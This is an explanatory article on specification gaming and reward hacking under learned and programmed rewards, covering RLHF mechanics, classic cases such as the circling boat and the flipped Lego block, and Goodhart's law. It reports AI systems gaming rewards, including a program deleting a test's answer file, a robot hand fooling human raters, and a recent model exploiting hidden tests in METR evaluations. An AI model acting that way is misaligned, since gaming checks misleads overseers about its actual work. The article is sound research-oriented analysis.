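# Specification gaming with learned rewards: why policies exploit a reward before its curve levels off

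## Rewards, reward models and the curves that track them

Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies the literal terms of an objective without producing the outcome its designers intended. Much of the evidence about it comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system acts, receives a numerical score called a reward, and is adjusted to score higher. In one early case, an agent in a boat-racing game circled a few targets for points and never finished the race. A program computed the reward in that game, but nobody can write a program that recognises a good summary or a helpful answer. Developers of language models (systems that generate text, like the one behind ChatGPT) therefore commonly train a second model, called a reward model, on human judgements and use its output as the reward. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The reward model makes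 mistakes, including scoring some responses too highly, and training can push the language model towards those responses.

The policy is the system being trained, viewed as a rule that gives each possible response a probability. Its designers have a true objective, but they usually cannot measure it directly, so training maximises a proxy reward instead. The proxy can come from a reward model, which learns from human or AI judgements, or it can be a programmed reward, which fixed code computes. Examples of programmed rewards are a game score and the result of unit tests (short programs that check whether a piece of software works).

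Summarisation is a convenient example because the true objective is easy to state and the proxy has a known flaw. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained language models to summarise Reddit posts in under 48 tokens (words or pieces of words). They wanted the summaries to convey the post faithfully to someone who cannot read it. Their reward model was biased towards longer summaries. When human editors improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. The example here is a hypothetical summariser whose reward model has a stronger form of this bias.

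### One training step

The policy receives a post and samples several summaries of it, and the reward model scores each one. The scores below are invented, but the arithmetic comes from a common algorithm.

| Sampled summary | Score | Score minus mean | Advantage | Its probability then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, accurate | 1 | −0.5 | −0.45 | falls |
| Short, misses the poster's question | 0 | −1.5 | −1.34 | falls |
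| Long, accurate | 3 | +1.5 | +1.34 | rises |
| Long, half of it padding | 2 | +0.5 | +0.45 | rises |

The mean score is 1.5. The advantage expresses how much better or worse than that average a response scored, and it sets the direction and size of the update. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, writes the core of the update roughly as

change in parameters ∝ advantage × ∇ log π(response | prompt)

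where π is the policy and the second factor is the direction, among all the adjustable numbers inside the model, that makes this response more likely. A positive advantage moves the policy in that direction and a negative one moves it the opposite way. No other information about quality enters. In the table, the padded summary gains probability and the short accurate one loses it, although most readers would rank them the other way round. One step changes little, partly because the usual algorithms cut off the incentive to raise a response's probability further within a step once it has risen past a set ratio. A full run has thousands of steps or more.

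Algorithms differ in where they get the average. PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the method in most early RLHF work, trains an additional model to predict how much reward to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning, introduced GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which drops that additional model and compares each response with others to the same prompt. For a group of G responses with scores r₁ to r_G, the advantage of response i is

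Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. In the table it comes to about 1.12. The *DeepSeekMath* experiments used groups of 64.

Dividing by the standard deviation can amplify small biases. If the four scores had been 0.01, 0, 0.03 and 0.02, the advantages would have been the same. So when four summaries are about equally good and only a slight bonus for length separates their scores, that bonus still produces a full-sized update. Lambert points out that the division gives extra weight to prompts on which the scores barely vary, and describes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that subtracts the mean but skips the division.

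The same formula works with a programmed reward, such as 1 for a right answer in mathematics and 0 for a wrong one. If every response in a group passes, or every one fails, the differences from the mean are all zero and the group contributes nothing to the update. The denominator is also zero, so the version of GRPO in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) includes a small constant to keep the division stable.

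### How comparisons become a score

People who judge summaries for training usually see two at a time and pick the better one. Turning those choices into a single number per summary takes a statistical assumption, the Bradley-Terry model. It holds that the chance of a person choosing one response over another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

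Equal scores mean that a judge has a 50% chance of preferring either summary. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring summary's chance to about 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to about 88%. In the table, the padded summary leads the short, accurate one by a point, so the reward model in effect predicts that a judge would prefer the padded one about 73% of the time.

The reward model itself is typically a language model with a small added layer that outputs one number. Developers fit it by adjusting its parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair they minimise

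loss = −log P(chosen preferred to rejected)

which is about 0.13 if the chosen summary leads by two points and about 2.13 if it trails by two, so confident errors cost the most. Only differences enter the formula. Adding ten to every score changes nothing, and the zero point is therefore arbitrary: Stiennon and colleagues shifted theirs so that the summaries written by the original posters averaged zero. A rising reward curve consequently has no natural ceiling at which the policy would count as good.

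The loss has no term for accuracy, coverage or length either. If length helps predict which summary people chose, the reward model will learn to use it. People's choices are also an imperfect record of what the designers want. In the Reddit project, after careful instruction and monitoring, the hired labellers agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons. The researchers agreed with one another on only 73%, so 77% is respectable, but it still leaves a good deal of noise for a model to fit.

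Some developers prompt an existing language model to act as judge. Lambert reproduces one widely used prompt, which includes an instruction to ignore the length of the answers. The judge's verdicts can replace a reward model's scores or supply the comparisons used to train one. In either case, training optimizes the policy against an approximate measure, as it does with a learned reward.

Most experiments freeze the reward model once they have fitted it. The policy keeps changing, so the frozen model eventually scores text unlike anything in the comparisons it was fitted to. Other experiments update the reward model as the policy changes. Stiennon and colleagues describe a cycle of collecting comparisons on the current policy's output, refitting the reward model and training the policy again, though they revised the procedure as they went and did not follow the cycle exactly. *DeepSeekMath*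 tried a more automatic version, which continued to train the reward model on new samples from the policy and mixed in 10% of older data.

### The penalty for moving away

Developers rarely want the highest reward at any price. The usual objective subtracts a charge for moving away from the starting policy, here π₀, which is normally a model that has already learned from written examples:

maximise the average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

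Here x is the prompt, y the response, and β a number that the developer chooses. KL divergence is a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved. To compute it, take responses from the current policy, and average the logarithm of how many times more likely each has become:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = average of log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto one kind of response, and it keeps the policy's output close to the text the reward model was trained on, where the reward model's scores are more reliable.

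Suppose β is 0.1 and a padded summary earns one point more than a plain one. If training makes the padded summary ten times as likely as it was at the start, the penalty is 0.1 × ln 10, or about 0.23, which is less than the point gained by padding. The penalty reaches one point only when the padded summary is about 22,000 times as likely as it was at the start. For a 40-token summary, that takes an increase of only about 28% in the probability of each token. The penalty does limit drift, but it is the same for a move towards accuracy as for an equal move towards padding.

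RLHF with PPO usually subtracts the penalty from the reward before computing advantages, while GRPO as first published adds it to the objective as a separate term. *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025), a theoretical paper on training with programmed rewards, notes that many implementations of GRPO set β to zero, which removes the penalty. The usual objective is therefore not universal, and it is worth checking whether a given experiment used a penalty.

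### Three curves

A chart of "reward" over a training run can show any of three quantities.

| Curve | Prompts | Scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Training reward | those that training uses | the proxy reward |
| Validation reward | prompts held out from training | the same proxy reward |
| Gold reward | ideally held-out prompts | a more trusted score that training never uses |

Validation reward is measured on posts that were not used in training, but it comes from the same reward model. Only the gold curve uses a different measure of quality. If the summariser has learned to pad its summaries in general, it will also pad summaries of unfamiliar posts. The reward model will overrate those in the same way, and validation reward will rise alongside training reward. Lambert notes in *Lecture 9* of his course on the subject that, under over-optimisation, the proxy score improves on the validation set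 as well.

Developers normally see the first two, because another call to the reward model takes very little compute. Human gold judgements are slow and expensive to collect, and it takes many of them to detect a small change. Stiennon and colleagues did collect them, by asking labellers to compare summaries from policies optimised to different degrees, but this gives a handful of points and not a running curve. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this expense by using a large reward model instead of people to label the comparisons and supply the gold score. This makes it practical to plot the gold score at every step, but it assumes that the large model's scores behave like human judgements.

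A policy can be checked with a second reward model that it was not trained against. Lambert describes an experiment at the AI company Anthropic in which researchers split their human comparisons in half, fitted a reward model to each half, trained a policy against one model and scored it with both. After roughly 150,000 training samples, gains on the first model stopped carrying over to the second. A held-out reward model like this can reveal errors peculiar to the model used in training, but it is a weaker test for errors that both models share. For example, if the labellers favoured long answers, both halves of the data contain that preference.

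OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later because the model endorsed almost anything users told it. Its training had included a learned reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to Lambert's account of OpenAI's review, the offline evaluations looked fine and users in trials preferred the new version. Expert testers had remarked that it "felt off", but none of the evaluations used to decide on its release measured flattery.

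### What the terms cover

Authors agree more on the phenomenon than on what to call it. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) describes specification gaming as exploiting a poor choice of reward, which many others call reward hacking. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses "reward hacking" as a synonym for over-optimisation and defines it strictly, as a regime in which true reward falls as proxy reward rises. Lambert's lecture applies the term to models that exploit graders and test software.

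Specification gaming is meeting an objective literally while missing its purpose. Reward hacking is specification gaming where the objective is a reward used in training, and an exploit is a particular behaviour of this kind, such as padding. Over-optimisation is defined by the reward curves instead, as further training that raises the proxy reward while the gold reward stalls or falls. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes the common pattern with a fixed learned reward, in which the proxy score almost always improves but true quality improves only for an initial period.

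A policy can start exploiting a reward model long before gold reward starts to fall. Early in training, the summariser may learn both to cover more of each post and to pad its summaries. As long as the better coverage outweighs the padding, gold reward rises, and on the strict definition nothing has gone wrong, even though the padding is already earning reward from the reward model. Anyone who wants to know when exploitation begins therefore has to look for the behaviour itself.

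Over-optimisation also differs from overfitting, in which a system does well on its training data and worse on new data *under the same measure*. An overfitted summariser would score highly on the posts it trained on and poorly on fresh ones, and the gap would be visible in the validation curve. An over-optimised summariser scores highly on both, but readers like its summaries less. The terms are used loosely here as well. Stiennon and colleagues write that the process "eventually overfits" in the caption to a chart of human preference falling under heavy optimisation. The reward model can certainly overfit the comparisons it was trained on, and this may be one source of the errors that a policy exploits, but that is different from the policy overfitting.

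Goal misgeneralisation is another failure, and it can occur even when the reward is correct. Shah and colleagues give the example of an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order. During training, a red expert visited them in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers substituted a red "anti-expert" that took the wrong order, the agent followed that too and collected negative reward. The programmed reward therefore reflected the failure, whereas an exploit earns high reward. A summariser with a flawless reward could fail the same way. If every training post stated its main point in the first sentence, copying that sentence would work well in training, and the policy might keep doing it on posts that leave the point until the end. The flawless reward would give those summaries low scores, whereas a reward model biased towards length would score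 padded summaries of the same posts too highly.

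## Classic cases of specification gaming

Researchers have reported specification gaming in simulated robots, evolved circuits and video games, in a few cases as far back as the early 1980s. Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at the AI company DeepMind, compiled a widely used collection, *Specification Gaming Examples*, one copy of which has 62 entries. Some of the systems exploited rewards for intermediate steps, some exploited rewards that measured the wrong quantity, and others exploited bugs in the software. Most of the older cases used a programmed reward. Cases with a learned reward are rarer but closer to the way developers train language models.

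### Rewards for intermediate progress

An agent that starts with random actions may never finish a race, so it would learn nothing from a reward for finishing. Designers therefore often add smaller rewards for steps along the way, a practice called reward shaping.

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, OpenAI, 2016) describes an agent trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people take the goal of the game to be finishing quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but players earn points only by hitting targets along the route. Clark and Amodei expected the score to reflect the goal of finishing, so they used it as the reward. The trained agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each pass to hit them just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the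 wrong way along the track, but its average score was 20% higher than that of human players.

Circling in a loop also earned more reward than any boat could earn by completing the course normally, so the agent was not stuck on a poor solution that more training would have corrected.

Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, treat the points for targets as a shaping reward. They note that shaping can change which policy is best unless it is potential-based. A potential-based reward equals the change in some fixed measure Φ of the situation, such as closeness to the goal:

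shaping reward = Φ(new situation) − Φ(old situation)

An agent that goes in a loop earns no net reward, because its gains and losses cancel by the time it returns to where it started (ignoring the discount that many algorithms apply to later rewards).

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm tried to train an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they programmed a reward for riding towards the goal but no penalty for riding away, so the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

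If the reward had been one point per metre of approach, with no penalty for moving away, the agent could have earned points by riding in circles. On a circle with a 30-metre radius and a distant goal, each lap takes the bicycle 60 metres closer and then 60 metres further away. The agent would earn 60 points every lap, whereas a potential-based reward would subtract points for moving away and total zero. Riding in a circle of the right size is also physically stable, so it suited the balancing half of the task.

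*Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations* (Ng et al., 1999) describes a soccer robot with a similar programmed reward, for touching the ball. The robot learned to go to the ball and vibrate against it, touching it as often as possible.

### The wrong quantity measured

A reward can also describe the final outcome badly. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), Popov and colleagues wanted a robot arm to place a red Lego block on top of a blue one. The programmed reward was for the height of the red block's bottom face while the arm was not touching the block. The arm turned the red block upside down, which put its bottom face about one block's height above the table, the same height as in a correct stack.

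According to Krakovna and colleagues, a fuller specification would also require the top face to be above the bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. People can describe the task to each other without stating either condition, so it is easy to miss one, and the incomplete specification is often easier to satisfy.

Krčah ran into nearly the same fault in 2008 while evolving simulated robots. He wanted creatures that could jump, and scored them on the height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground. The creatures that scored well had a long vertical pole for a body and flipped over instead of jumping. In 2004 Vamplew reported a Lego robot that was rewarded for staying on a marked track. It could turn left, turn right or move forward. By alternating the two turns, it could creep backwards along a straight stretch and stay on the track without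 having to take a curve.

In each of these cases, the measure matches the aim for the behaviours the designers had in mind. For example, the height of a block's bottom face is a reasonable test of stacking if the block stays upright. The measure fails only for behaviours the designers did not think of, and a search that tries enough behaviours can find one of these. Krakovna and colleagues add that a better algorithm may find an intricate exploit that a weaker one would miss, so the same slightly wrong reward can become a bigger problem as algorithms improve.

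### Flaws in the simulator or the software

Many of the strangest cases come from evolutionary search, which generates many candidate designs, scores each one, and makes altered copies of the best. Unlike RLHF, it uses no policy gradient or advantage, but it still selects whatever scores highly. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) collected and fact-checked first-hand accounts from researchers in the field. The scores in the following cases were all programmed rather than learned.

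Feldt (1998) evolved programs for landing aircraft in a simulation that penalised large forces. Some programs produced forces so large that the number overflowed and the simulator recorded it as zero, which gave them a perfect score. In another case from the collection, a search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms placed all the atoms in the same spot, because the physics model handled overlapping atoms incorrectly.

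In 2013, Weimer described two failures of GenProg, a system that repairs programs by evolutionary search. One test checked whether a sorting program's output was in order, and the repaired program always returned an empty list, which counts as sorted. This is again a case of measuring the wrong quantity. Another test compared the program's output with correct answers stored in a file. The repaired program deleted that file and output nothing, so the comparison found no difference. Deleting the file is a small example of what Krakovna and colleagues call reward tampering, which is interference with the reward or the representation of the objective. Developers who use unit tests as a programmed reward for language models have to guard against the same two failures.

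Closing one loophole can also leave another open. In an experiment with self-copying computer programs, which the list credits to Wilke and colleagues (2001), a researcher wanted to stop the programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. He measured each new mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. The programs then evolved to copy slowly in the test environment and quickly outside it. After he randomised the test inputs to make the environment harder to recognise, the surviving programs used their faster methods only some of the time, so some passed the test by chance.

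Reinforcement learning produces similar exploits. Le Paine and colleagues (2019) trained an agent to stack two blocks so that the upper one would stay in contact with a wall sensor, which determined the reward. The agent exploited a simulator bug by pressing a block against the sensor in a precise way, so that the sensor stayed active after contact ended. Baker and colleagues (2019) used PPO to train agents to play hide-and-seek, and some seekers launched themselves into the air by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle.

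Krakovna and colleagues argue that simulator bugs are only one form of a wider problem, false assumptions in the task specification, which can also occur in the real world. In their hypothetical example, the designers of a system for managing road traffic might assume, without ever having thought about it, that the routing software has no security holes, and a capable system might find one.

The paused Tetris game belongs here only loosely, because pausing is a normal feature of the game. Tom Murphy (2013), in *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings and Time Travel*, built a program called PlayFun to play Nintendo games. With no general definition of winning, it searched ahead for button presses that would increase certain values in the game's memory that had gone up while a person played. When it was about to lose at Tetris, it paused the game indefinitely,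 which kept those values from falling. Its objective came from recorded play, so this case falls between a programmed score and a learned one.

### Learned rewards and human judges

Clark and Amodei suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the boat from circling. They also foresaw that a neural network supplying the reward might give high scores to situations that match no reasonable goal.

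Six months later, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied the approach to Atari games and simulated robots. A person watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of the agent's behaviour and chose the better clip in each pair. The researchers fitted a reward model to these choices using the Bradley-Terry formula and trained the policy on the model's predictions. The judging, fitting and training ran at the same time, so the person kept judging new clips as the policy changed.

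The robot hand example comes from this project, though OpenAI describes it in a post about the work, *Learning from human preferences*, and not in the paper. The task was to grasp an object, and the reward came from a model of choices made by people who saw the scene through a camera. The policy moved the hand between the camera and the object, so that the hand only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers then added thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

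The reward model may have predicted the evaluators' preferences correctly. If they preferred clips in which the hand seemed to hold the object, even a perfect model of their choices would have rewarded the illusion. More comparisons from the same viewpoint would not have helped, because the evaluators lacked the information to tell a real grasp from a false one.

A different weakness appeared in Pong, a game in which each player tries to knock a ball past the other's paddle. As a test, Christiano and colleagues gathered all of their comparisons at the start of training instead of spreading them out. A program labeled the comparisons by preferring the clip that earned more game reward, so no evaluator could have been misled. The policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events. The researchers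 attribute this to the policy's situations changing as it learned, when the reward model had captured only part of the true reward. An untrained Pong player loses many points and wins few, so its clips presumably contain much more information about losing points than about winning them.

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, tested this weakness more directly in nine games. They first trained the policy to imitate recorded human play, then trained it on a learned reward. Most runs again used synthetic labels. The largest label budget was 6,800 comparisons over 50 million steps of play, which covered less than 1% of what the agent did. The reward model kept learning throughout, except in one experiment where the researchers froze the reward model from their best run of each game and used it to train a new agent from scratch.

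Agents trained on a finished reward model did not do significantly better in any game, and they did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In the one run plotted for each of these three games, the reward model's total rose over time while the game score, which served as the gold reward, fell steeply. Krakovna's list briefly describes what the agents were doing.

| Game | Event worth points | Behaviour that the frozen model rewarded |
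|---|---|---|
| Hero | shooting a spider | shots that barely miss it |
| Montezuma's Revenge | picking up a key | a move that seems to lead to the key but does not |
| Private Eye | capturing a suspect | actions that seem to lead to a capture but do not |

All three are near misses, and Ibarz and colleagues link them to the timing of the learned reward. Their clips lasted about 1.7 seconds, and the reward model's fit depends on the total reward over a clip, so the model can place the reward slightly too early and still predict most comparisons correctly. This is harmless if the agent goes on to pick up the key, but a policy can also repeat the approach and collect the early reward each time without ever picking up the key.

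With a reward model that kept learning, the researchers found no persistent exploitation. The game score did drop temporarily while the model's reward rose, especially when the labels were noisy. They attributed the recovery to the exploit soon appearing in the clips sent for comparison and receiving a low rating, after which the reward model adjusts. They concluded that fresh feedback effectively prevents reward hacking in Atari games. This is good evidence that fresh feedback works against exploits the labeller can see, but it does not cover cases like the robot hand, in which the labeller approves of the exploit. It is also less reassuring for language models, since most experiments with them keep the reward model frozen.

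Ibarz and colleagues also trained agents with human labellers, and in Pong, Breakout and Montezuma's Revenge the results were clearly worse than with synthetic labels. In Pong and Breakout, the labeller prioritised hitting the ball over scoring points, so the agent sometimes benefited from dropping the ball because play restarted with an easy hit. In Montezuma's Revenge, the labeller marked down clips in which the character died, although the game does not penalise death, and the policy became passive. The labellers also tended to prefer clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring. The researchers found that this trapped the agent in repetitive, fruitless behaviour instead of encouraging it to explore.

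Labelling errors explain part of the gap. The labellers made mistakes in roughly 5 to 10% of comparisons, which had little effect in most games but substantially hurt results in Montezuma's Revenge. When the researchers compared the learned reward with the score, they had only one human-labelled run per game to inspect. The behaviour in Pong and Breakout is harder to attribute to noise, because it follows from what the labeller chose to reward.

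A learned reward can come from a classifier instead of comparisons. Singh (2019) described a robot arm rewarded by a classifier trained to distinguish pictures of the completed task from other pictures. The arm was supposed to push a green object onto a red marker. Instead, it moved in a peculiar way that made the classifier output a success probability of 1.0 while the object was still in the wrong place. The classifier's training examples of failure included nothing like that movement.

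### Krakovna's list as evidence

Krakovna published her list in April 2018 with 30 entries merged from collections by Gwern Branwen, Catherine Olsson, Alex Irpan, Lehman and others. Anyone could submit a new case through an online form. She edited the summaries and checked that each case fitted the definition and was not just surprising. Krakovna and colleagues reported that the list had grown to around 60 entries by April 2020.

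These cases show that the behaviour exists and that similar faults recur in unrelated projects. The bicycle and the boat both went in circles for reward, 18 years apart and with different algorithms. The Lego arm and the jumping creatures both exploited a reward based on the height of the wrong part. There are dozens of such cases, many from experienced researchers, so careless design is a much weaker explanation than it would be for a single case.

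The list cannot show how often specification gaming happens. It includes only exploits that somebody noticed and chose to submit, and it omits runs in which the agent did as intended. The spreadsheet has no column for frequency, though a few descriptions mention it, as when hiders in the hide-and-seek game ran away endlessly with a box "in rare cases". The frozen-model experiment by Ibarz and colleagues is more useful here because the total number of games is known. Performance collapsed in three of the nine. That is still a small sample, and the games were chosen partly because some of them are hard to explore.

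The entries are also uneven. About 25 of the 62 describe evolutionary search or simulated evolution, and 14 credit the collection by Lehman and colleagues, so the two collections are not independent. These cases support the general claim that strong selection finds flaws in a score, but they are weaker evidence about how a policy gradient strengthens an exploit. One entry rests on a tweet about a robot vacuum cleaner that learned to drive backwards because it had no bumper sensors at the back, and another rests on a Hacker News comment. Only seven involve a reward learned from people or examples. One of those seven is really a programming error, in which a code change reversed the sign of a text generator's reward and the model learned to produce obscene text.

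Summaries can also get details of the originals wrong. *Specification Gaming Examples* describes the bicycle as circling the goal, but in the original experiments it circled the starting point. Krakovna and colleagues cite the 2017 paper for the robot hand, but the account is in the accompanying post. Neither error changes the lesson, but both are reasons to check the original before relying on a detail.

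Some entries depend on a judgement about intent. An agent in Montezuma's Revenge made a key reappear through what might be a bug or a deliberate feature of the game. Krakovna and colleagues compare the flipped Lego block with a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, that surprised human experts and was pivotal in its second game against Lee Sedol. They place these two unexpected solutions at opposite ends of a spectrum and acknowledge that they have no objective way to draw the line.

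The list offers little evidence of when exploitation begins, because it has no column for the training step at which an exploit appeared and most descriptions cover only the finished behaviour. OpenAI's account of the boat, for example, gives its final score and route but not when in training it started to circle. The curves from the three Atari games are a rare exception.

### Cheating by a recent language model

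Specification gaming is now common enough in language models to interfere with measuring what they can do. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June 2026 to estimate the model's 50% time horizon. This is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Programmed checks, including hidden tests, score many such tasks.

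METR counts a model as cheating when it improves its result by exploiting bugs in the evaluation or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits into its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic software for running agents. The estimate of the model's time horizon depends heavily on how the cheating attempts are treated.

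| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest of the three estimates is about 24 times the lowest, and METR does not regard any of them as a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, and there were few of those to begin with. Only five of the 228 tasks are designed to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. METR judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors, which makes the highest estimate hard to believe as a measure of ability.

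METR believes that the prompts used to run the evaluation and the exact wording of the tasks can also affect the cheating rate. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

These evaluation results do not show when the model learned the behaviour. Training on coding tasks with programmed rewards may have reinforced similar exploits in GPT-5.6 Sol. The model may instead have drawn on descriptions of such tricks in human-written text, or worked out the exploit from the task itself. METR tested the model after its training had finished, so its data cannot distinguish between these possibilities. To date the behaviour, researchers would need to run the same tasks on copies of the model saved at successive points in training.

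## How a learned reward comes to have exploitable errors

A reward model generalises from a limited set of judgements, so it scores some responses too high and others too low. These errors would largely cancel if the policy drew its responses at random, but training raises the probability of any response that scores well, whether because it is good or because the reward model overrates it.

### Where the errors come from

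A set of comparisons covers very little of what a policy can write. With a 48-token limit, as in the Reddit project, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are more than 10²⁰⁰ possible summaries. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but the sensible ones still far outnumber the comparisons people could judge. Many scoring rules fit the same comparisons about equally well but score other summaries differently. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested a recent reward model with eight billion parameters on 1,024 labelled pairs of responses. It gave the preferred response the higher score in 72.3% of them. Faulty labels presumably explain some of the misses, but the model could still be wrong about many of the pairs.

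Reward models also learn to reward features that merely accompany quality, such as length. Gao and colleagues suggest that informative answers may tend to be both longer and better. But a policy can make its answers longer without making them more informative. To separate length from informativeness, the comparisons would have to include enough long, empty answers and short, informative ones. Huang and colleagues list markdown formatting, certain phrases and emojis as other features that policies exploit, and the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) adds an authoritative tone.

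One of Huang and colleagues' baseline runs, which used GRPO and a fixed learned reward, shows the effect of length. On a benchmark of chat responses, the trained policy's answers were about 36% longer than the starting policy's. Its win rate rose by 9.8 percentage points, but by only 7.2 points under a length-adjusted version of the score. Adjusting for length therefore removes about a quarter of the apparent improvement.

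Raters also make mistakes, and random mistakes do less harm than shared biases. Suppose one summary should beat another in 88% of comparisons, but raters press the wrong button 10% of the time. It will win about 80% instead. The reward model will then underestimate the gap between the two summaries, but with enough data it will still rank them correctly. If raters share a bias, more data only makes the reward model learn it more precisely. The robot hand that appeared to grasp an object exploited an error of this kind. Wang and colleagues argue that a reward built from an AI judge's verdicts likewise inherits the judge's biases and blind spots.

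The remaining source of error is text unlike the reward model's training data, which becomes more common as the policy changes and the reward model stays frozen. The fitting process does not keep scores accurate on such text, and more comparisons between typical responses from the starting policy would help little.

Huang and colleagues describe a reward model that learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy learned to exploit this pattern and kept doing so, and training collapsed. They do not trace the error to particular comparisons. Perhaps apologies accompanied good answers in the data, for example when an assistant corrected an earlier mistake, and the reward model learned to score the apology as well as the correction highly. If so, the comparisons would have contained few needless apologies for raters to mark down. This single case illustrates the mechanism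 but does not show how often it occurs.

### Why selection favours overrated responses

The simplest way to optimise against a reward model is best-of-n sampling, in which the policy generates n responses and a program keeps the one with the highest score from the reward model. Best-of-n sampling doesn't change the policy's parameters, so the arithmetic is easier than for reinforcement learning.

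Suppose that each response has a true quality V and that the reward model adds an error X, giving a proxy score U = V + X. Let V and X be independent, and let each follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The variance of U is then 2, so its standard deviation is about 1.41. The largest of 16 draws from a standard normal averages about 1.77, so the winning proxy score averages 1.77 × 1.41, or about 2.5. Quality and error vary equally, so on average each accounts for half of any given score:

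E[V | U] = U / 2

The winner's expected true quality and expected error are therefore each about 1.25. The reward model's errors average zero across all responses in this example, so the winner's expected error is positive only because it was chosen for having the highest score.

A less accurate reward model widens the gap between proxy score and true quality. If the standard deviation of the error is 2 instead of 1, the winner's proxy score averages about 3.9 but its true quality averages only about 0.8, so four-fifths of the apparent gain is error.

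In both versions, selection improves quality, and sampling more responses improves it further. Independent, normally distributed error reduces the gain but never makes true quality fall. True quality can fall only with other kinds of error, such as heavy-tailed error, where a few responses are enormously overrated, or error that grows at the expense of quality, as when padding takes the place of facts in a summary with a length limit.

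To see the effect of rare but very large errors, suppose a reward model scores 999 of every 1,000 responses perfectly and overrates the other one by 100 to 200 points, whatever its quality.

| Responses sampled | Winner's true quality, normal error | Winner's true quality, rare huge error |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.25 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| 5,000 | 2.6 | 0.1 |

The reward model with rare errors does better at first because most of its scores are exactly right. But above about 700 samples, the batch usually contains a hugely overrated response, which gets the highest score regardless of its quality. Expected quality then falls back towards zero, the average for a randomly picked response, but not below it, because these errors are unrelated to quality.

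Quality can fall below its starting level only if high-scoring responses are worse than average. This cannot happen if quality and proxy score follow a joint normal distribution with a positive correlation, because a higher score then always predicts higher quality. The relationship between the two must therefore change at high scores.

### Goodhart's law

These effects are all forms of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguished four mechanisms behind the law.

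Regressional Goodhart occurs whenever the proxy correlates imperfectly with the goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on agents that are part of the world they act in, gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. It describes this form as the easiest to beat, because Bayesian reasoning can correct for it. The best-of-16 calculation is another example, and the correction there is to halve every score. Halving corrects the overestimate of the winner's quality but leaves the ranking unchanged, so the same response still wins.

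In extremal Goodhart, optimisation leaves the range in which the proxy and the true goal were correlated. For example, a language model may produce text unlike the reward model's training data. *Embedded Agency* notes that this form is harder to anticipate, since behaviour can change sharply as optimisation gets stronger.

Causal Goodhart occurs when the proxy and the goal are related but the proxy does not cause the goal. As *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) notes, intervening on one may then fail to affect the other. For example, making an answer longer may not make it better.

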